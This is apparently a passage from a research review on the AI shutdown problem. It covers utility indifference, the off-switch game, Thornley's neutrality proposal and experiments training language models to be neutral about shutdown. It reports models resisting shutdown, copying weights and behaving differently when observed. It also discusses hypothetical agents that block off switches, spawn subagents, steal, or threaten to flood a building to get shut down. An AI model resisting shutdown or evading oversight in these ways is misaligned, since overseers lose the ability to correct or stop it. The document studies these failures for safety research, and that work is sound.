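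The form of the misbehaviour may change more than its frequency during training. The replication also followed a small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of its later training. The sum of the four rates of misbehaviour hardly changed (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points). Copying weights became less common while behaving differently under observation became more common, so a test that measured only copying would have given a misleadingly good result.

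Some evidence also suggests that a model's description of itself affects its choices. In an experiment from *The Artificial Self*, a model had to choose between a harmful act and a shutdown that would end its chance to pursue its goal. Changing the identity described in the prompt affected the outcome about as much as changing the goal. An explanation based only on the task would not predict this result, but either imitation or a trained character could explain it, because a different identity gives the model a different part to play.

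Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for self-preservation in systems up to mid-2025 as "weakly plausible". None of the studies they reviewed, whether on self-preservation or other properties, gives strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory. They note that researchers pay more attention to striking results than to negative ones, so the review probably overrepresents positive findings. The rating doesn't cover the models in the 2026 experiments, but many of those experiments also use artificial scenarios.

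A direct test would keep the task, the wording and the permanence of the shutdown the same, and change only which system is shut down. Davaripour's small study includes this contrast, presenting Qwen3.5-0.8B with shutdowns of itself and of other processes, and altering its internal activity to try to make it accept them. The intervention changed four answers, all about the model's own shutdown, but each changed in only one of the two orders in which the options appeared. Four such changes are too few to show that the model represents its own shutdown differently from that of other processes.

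A larger version could vary which system faces shutdown (the current conversation, another conversation with the same weights, an unrelated model or an ordinary program) and whether an equally good replacement would finish the work. A model that cared only about the task would accept any shutdown with a good replacement. One that objected to deleting minds in general would protect other models as well as itself. A model with a preference about its own continuation should still resist when the replacement is just as good, but only if the system at risk is the one it identifies as itself.

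## Can a capable agent be indifferent to its own continuation?

A goal usually gives an agent some reason to keep running, and several researchers have tried to remove that reason without making the agent useless. In Elliott Thornley's 2024 version of this *shutdown problem*, the agent must shut down when someone presses a button, must not try to prevent or cause the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. The difficulty is meeting all three requirements at once, since a machine that does nothing except obey the button already meets the first two.

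### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Stuart Armstrong's proposal, *utility indifference* (2010), pays the agent for whatever it loses when somebody switches it off. Let U_N be the agent's normal goal, such as fetching coffee, and U_S a goal of shutting down safely. For an action a, the agent's utility is

$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S+\theta & \text{if somebody presses it}\end{cases}$$

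$$\theta=E[U_N\mid a,\text{no press}]-E[U_S\mid a,\text{press}]$$

so the compensation θ makes the two cases equally valuable on average. The coffee robot expects 0.9 if it keeps running and 0 if it doesn't, which makes θ 0.9. With a 0.2 chance of a press, leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (0 + 0.9) = 0.90. Blocking the switch is still worth 0.85, so the robot leaves it alone.

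In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, examined this idea in a paper on *corrigible* agents. Besides tolerating shutdown, a corrigible agent doesn't deceive its programmers, repairs safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' control as the system changes. Utility indifference doesn't achieve all of this. Putting θ into the expected utility of an action gives

$$EU(a)=E[U_N\mid a,\text{no press}]$$

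so the agent plans as if it were certain that nobody will press the button. If the wire to the switch breaks and a repair would cost 0.01, the robot won't make the repair, because a working switch is worth nothing to it.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, adds that such an agent will make long-term investments even if it will almost certainly stop before they pay off. Suppose the robot can fetch one coffee now or spend the day preparing to fetch three tomorrow, and there is a 90 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off tonight. Preparing yields 0.3 coffees on average, but the robot values it at three coffees, so it prepares.

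Soares and colleagues also found that the agent has a reason to "manage the news". Suppose the coffee machine is broken on half of all mornings, so the robot expects 0.5 coffees. It could arrange for someone to press the button whenever the machine is broken. The button would then stay unpressed only when the machine worked, so the formula would value this plan at 1. The robot would give up almost half a coffee to set up this arrangement, even though it produces no extra coffee.

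### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has a reason to keep its off switch working. Its goal is to do what a human wants, but it is unsure what that is. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait, which gives the human a chance to switch it off.

Suppose the robot's action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the human, who knows which. Acting immediately is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 on average, and the robot switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Leaving the decision to the human is therefore worth 4 more than acting immediately.

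This gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If p is its probability that the action is good, acting is worth 18p − 8 and waiting is worth 10p. When acting is better than switching off, waiting therefore gains 8(1 − p). The human may also make mistakes, and the last column of the table shows how often the human can make the wrong decision, whether the action is good or bad, before the robot does better by acting alone.

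| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for an informed human | Gain from waiting | Human error rate above which the robot acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 9 | 0.8 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.08 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that even a robot that knows exactly what the human wants needs an off switch, because it may lack information that the human has and so make a disastrous choice. A robot may also be certain about what the human wants and be wrong. This could happen because its designers left the human's real preferences out of the possibilities it considers, or because it drew the wrong lesson from years of observing people. In either case, it would treat an attempt to switch it off as a human error.

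Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed particular mathematical forms for the robot's uncertainty and the human's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that these assumptions are usually unrealistic and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. It finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. This makes the robot's behaviour easier to predict, but doesn't guarantee that it will wait.

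### Preferences between futures of the same length

The off-switch game relies on the robot caring about what people want. Thornley looks for a safeguard that would still work if training gave an agent the wrong goal. His 2024 theorems show why this is hard to achieve with ordinary agents. They nearly always prefer either staying on or shutting down, and an agent with either preference will try to influence the shutdown button.

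Suppose a robot is indifferent between stopping now and running for another hour. If the extra hour becomes slightly more productive, the robot will prefer to keep running, and if it becomes slightly less productive, the robot will prefer to stop. This assumes that the robot's preferences are *complete*, which roughly means that if two options are equally good, any improvement to one makes it the preferred option. But preferences can be incomplete. In Thornley's example, someone chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream. They still choose at random after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, although they would always take mint with chips over plain mint.

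Thornley proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Such an agent picks the best of the one-hour lives available to it, but it chooses at random between a one-hour life and a two-hour life, however much more it could achieve with the extra hour.

This seems to suggest that the agent will resist shutdown at random. Thornley replies that a competent agent never chooses between guaranteed lengths, because it always allows some chance that an attempt to resist will fail, or that people will change their minds about switching it off. Resisting therefore only changes the probabilities of the different lengths. He also assumes that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely, just as someone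 who likes all the flavours on a prize wheel equally won't bribe the shop to fix the spin. It follows that the agent is *neutral*, meaning that it never gives anything up to shift probability between lengths.

In his main example, an agent cares only about making paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a longer life much more likely:

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
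|---|---|---|
| Life of one step | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) |
| Life of two steps | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares its options separately for each possible lifespan. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip than resisting, whether its life is short or long, so it allows shutdown even though its goal is bad.

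The agent can still plan ahead. Thornley shows that, under some further assumptions, it adds up an action's value for each possible length of its life and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose it can earn a user 1 dollar at the first step, or invest and earn 3 dollars at the second. Earning the dollar scores 1 for a short life and 1 for a long one, a total of 2. Investing scores 0 and 3, a total of 3, so the agent invests. It behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change when they will die.

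### The cost of neutrality

A person with that belief might be reckless, and Thornley accepts that neutral agents will be reckless too. In another of his examples, an agent can earn a user 1 dollar honestly or steal 2 dollars. Theft makes it 99 per cent likely that people will shut the agent down before it earns another 100 dollars, while honest work makes this only 1 per cent likely. Honest work brings in 100 dollars on average and theft brings in 3, but the neutral agent steals because theft pays a dollar more whether or not that shutdown happens.

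Thornley replies that people can shut this agent down, retrain it to dislike stealing, and try again. This is an advantage over an agent that resists, but somebody has to notice the theft and act in time. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents involving many kinds of AI harm, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them.

Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less capable. He imagines an agent that collects coins in a game that lasts two steps, or five if it presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect more coins. A neutral agent presses it only some of the time, even if the longer game offers a thousand times as many coins. Thorstad calls this a high "safety tax" and questions whether it is justified while the evidence that agents would resist shutdown in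 a catastrophe is weak. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because Thornley wants to prevent agents from doing whatever it takes to get a productive extra hour. People could recover much of the loss by deciding for themselves how long the agent should run.

Neutrality also leaves ways for an agent to interfere with its own shutdown. A neutral agent might build its factory on top of the off switch if that were the most convenient site. Thornley proposes installing several switches, since the agent is unlikely to block them all by accident. An agent that can bind itself in advance might also build a helper robot that resists shutdown only when this would make long lives look more productive. In Thornley's example, the helper raises the average earnings of the longest life from 2.5 to 3.3 by adding higher-earning cases to that group. Thornley expects such commitments to have large enough drawbacks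 that agents will rarely make them.

A more serious difficulty is that an agent may create subagents to help with its work, and these may keep running after the original stops (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018, *AGI Safety Literature Review*). Thornley answers that the easiest subagent to make is an exact copy, which would be neutral too. This is reassuring only if the agent lacks easy access to other kinds of software that could do the same work.

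### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley and colleagues train agents to be neutral by reducing the reward for choosing the same length repeatedly. The agent plays a series of identical games, and its reward in game i is

$$r_i=\lambda^{\,n-(i-1)/k}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

where c is its score, m is the best possible score for the length it chose, k is the number of lengths available, and n is how many times it has already chosen this length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by m removes the advantage of a long game with more to collect.

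Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two game lengths, and the agent chose the long game in its first two attempts. A perfect long game now earns 0.9, while a perfect short game earns about 1.11. The agent can't see or remember which lengths it chose earlier, so it can't alternate. Its best policy is to choose the length at random and then play as well as possible.

In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested this reward on agents that collect coins in small gridworlds. They measured neutrality on a scale from 0, for an agent that always chooses the same game length, to 1, for one that chooses two lengths equally often. In new gridworlds, agents with an ordinary reward scored 0, while agents with the new reward scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the learning algorithm. An agent that chose one length 78 per cent of the time would score about the same. The agents with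 the new reward also did 11 or 17 per cent better at collecting the coins available in the game length they had chosen. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices kept these agents from fitting their training worlds too closely. The coin score doesn't count the coins an agent misses by choosing a short game, so it doesn't answer Thorstad's objection.

They then trained four language models on 2,048 prompts. Most prompts offered an early or a late shutdown and a stronger or a weaker piece of work. Afterwards, the models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality on new tasks, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary training. They still nearly always chose the stronger work.

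A harder test checked whether the models would accept lower scores to delay shutdown. In one prompt, a model is summarising a legal case. It has a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown, with a summary that scores 3, and a 35 per cent chance of a late one, with a summary that scores 9. It can spend time on a script that reduces the chance of an early shutdown to 25 per cent, but its summary will then score 1 if shutdown is early or 7 if it is late. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent should decline it because it lowers the score for each shutdown time. The table shows how often the models accepted lower scores to influence shutdown in prompts like this one, and in a follow-up test where doing so raised the expected score by at most 0.6.

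| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, new reward | Small gains, ordinary training | Small gains, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

These are updated results from October 2026. Cullen and colleagues reran the experiments after finding that the order of the options had influenced some of the earlier results.

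The new reward reduced how often every model accepted worse results to influence shutdown, but a neutral agent would never do this, and all four models still did it in about two thirds or more of their answers on the main test. The reduction doesn't seem to be just noise, because random answers would move the rates towards 50 per cent, and two models fell below that when the gains were small. The models still chose to influence shutdown in 95 to 100 per cent of answers when doing so made the work better at one shutdown time and no worse at the other. The experiment therefore supports Thornley's prediction about the direction of the effect, but not his stronger claim that trained agents will allow shutdown whenever resisting would worsen their results. The models only chose between options with exact probabilities and scores, so the test doesn't show how they would respond to a real shutdown.

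### Agents that want to shut down

Designers could make shutdown an agent's goal instead of making the agent neutral about it. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed in 2025 that such an agent could do useful work as a means of getting itself shut down. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes two versions. In one, shutdown is the agent's primary goal, and it pursues a secondary goal only if it can't achieve the first. In the other, shutdown is its only goal, and people promise to switch it off once it has done a reasonable job.

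Both versions require people to keep the agent away from its own off switch, because otherwise it will switch itself off immediately and do no work. The advantage is that if the agent became more capable than people expected, it would use its new abilities to switch itself off, whereas an agent that wants to stay on might use them to escape control.

The main risk with an agent that wants to be shut down is that it will provoke people into doing it. Suppose it can do a ten-hour job, after which people will keep their promise to shut it down with probability 0.9. It could instead threaten to flood the building, which would get it shut down within an hour with probability 0.95. Even if the agent doesn't mind waiting, the threat is the better plan. To change this, people would have to make shutdown less likely after a threat than after good work. That would mean leaving a dangerous agent running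 when they most need to switch it off.

The goal also has to specify what counts as shutdown. An agent that wants to be off at noon may not care what happens afterwards, but one that wants never to run again has a reason to destroy its backups, and perhaps to stop anyone from rebuilding it. Thornley objects on practical grounds that agents that seek shutdown are unlikely to be very useful, because they will keep looking for quicker ways to stop.

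### Short planning horizons

An agent that gives no weight to the distant future has less to lose from shutdown. Designers can build such an agent by steeply discounting later rewards or by setting a deadline. In 2022, David Dalrymple suggested giving agents time-bounded utility functions, so that they prefer to shut down after a certain period.

Suppose a robot delivers one coffee an hour and counts only the coffees it will deliver in the next H hours. There is a 0.2 chance that somebody is about to switch it off permanently, and blocking the switch would take as long as delivering 5 coffees. Blocking gains 0.2H coffees on average, so the robot will leave the switch alone if H is less than 25.

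The same horizon also makes the robot worse at its job. Suppose it could give up 5 coffee deliveries to learn the layout of the building, and would then deliver an extra 0.2 coffees every hour. Over a horizon of H hours, this investment also gains 0.2H coffees and loses 5, so a robot with a horizon of less than 25 hours won't make it. A horizon short enough to remove the reason for blocking the switch removes the reason for every investment with the same gains and losses.

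Thornley proved a general version of this trade-off in 2024, showing that more patient agents will give up more to influence the shutdown button. If the robot instead discounts each later hour by a factor γ, it will give up at most 0.2/(1 − γ) coffees to block the switch. That is 2 coffees when γ is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.99. Designers could give short tasks to short-sighted agents and leave long-term planning to people, but people would then do much of the work that a capable agent was supposed to take over.

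A short horizon also doesn't prevent resistance when the robot gives up little by resisting. If blocking the switch means giving up 0.05 coffees, the robot will block it even if its horizon is only one hour. A deadline has a similar limit, because an agent that must finish by five o'clock may have no reason to run at six but still has a reason to stay on until five.

### Does indifference require more self-modelling?

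An agent can lack concern for its own continuation without representing it. For example, a short-sighted robot only adds up the coffees it expects to deliver soon. The safely interruptible learning rules and the negative rewards discussed earlier also work without a variable for shutdown. Even Armstrong's compensation can work without one if the button press gives the agent no other information about the world, because the agent can then make the same choices with a world model that leaves the button out.

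Leaving shutdown out of the world model is less reliable in a capable agent, because the agent may learn about shutdown by reading its own documentation or noticing that similar machines have off switches. Thornley considers giving an agent the false belief that shutdown is impossible, but notes that the agent might discover the truth or might change its other beliefs to fit the false one, perhaps even its beliefs about the laws of physics.

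A neutral agent can know all about its off switch, but it needs a more detailed model of its own future than an agent that resists shutdown. The coffee robot can resist with a single variable for whether it is running. A neutral agent has to compare its options separately for each time it might stop. It also has to distinguish shutdown from other ways it could stop working, or it will make no more effort to avoid being hit by a car than to avoid being switched off.

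Thornley's solution is to define shutdown as receiving a specific signal. In his example, a robot that collects rubbish will receive this signal at step five whatever it does. If it crosses a busy road now, it has an even chance of earning 4 or nothing, for an average of 2. If it waits for the traffic to clear, it earns 3. A collision doesn't count as shutdown, so both options have the same length, and the neutral robot waits because waiting earns more on average.

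Copies complicate the model further. *Human Control* (2023) represents the shutdown problem as a diagram of causes and effects, with separate variables for whether the agent decides to obey and whether the system and all its subagents have shut down. An agent that passes its work to a copy and then stops has obeyed the order, but the shutdown has failed. To avoid this, an agent that plans its own shutdown needs to recognise which other systems must stop with it.

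Off-switch designs also differ in which part of itself the agent has to model. The robot in the off-switch game has to recognise that its estimate of an action's value may be wrong and that the human knows more, but it doesn't have to represent its own existence after the decision. The calculation would be the same if the human had a button that vetoed the action and left the robot running.

These requirements apply most clearly to agents that plan. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes a yes-or-no shutdown variable in every act and uses it to define an agent that never blocks a shutdown people want or causes one they don't. But a variable in a researcher's definition needn't exist inside the agent. In the gridworlds that Cullen and colleagues used, the training program kept count of the lengths and calculated the reward.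 The agent only had to learn which moves to make, which it could do without a shutdown variable.

A learned habit like this may not extend to unfamiliar kinds of shutdown. An agent that is neutral about a button might still resist when someone cancels its server contract or revokes its password, unless it recognises that these would stop it too. Cullen and colleagues tested their language models on new tasks and on uncertain shutdown times, but the prompts always stated when shutdown might happen. A test in which the models had to infer this would show whether their neutrality depends on the wording or on a representation of what keeps them running.
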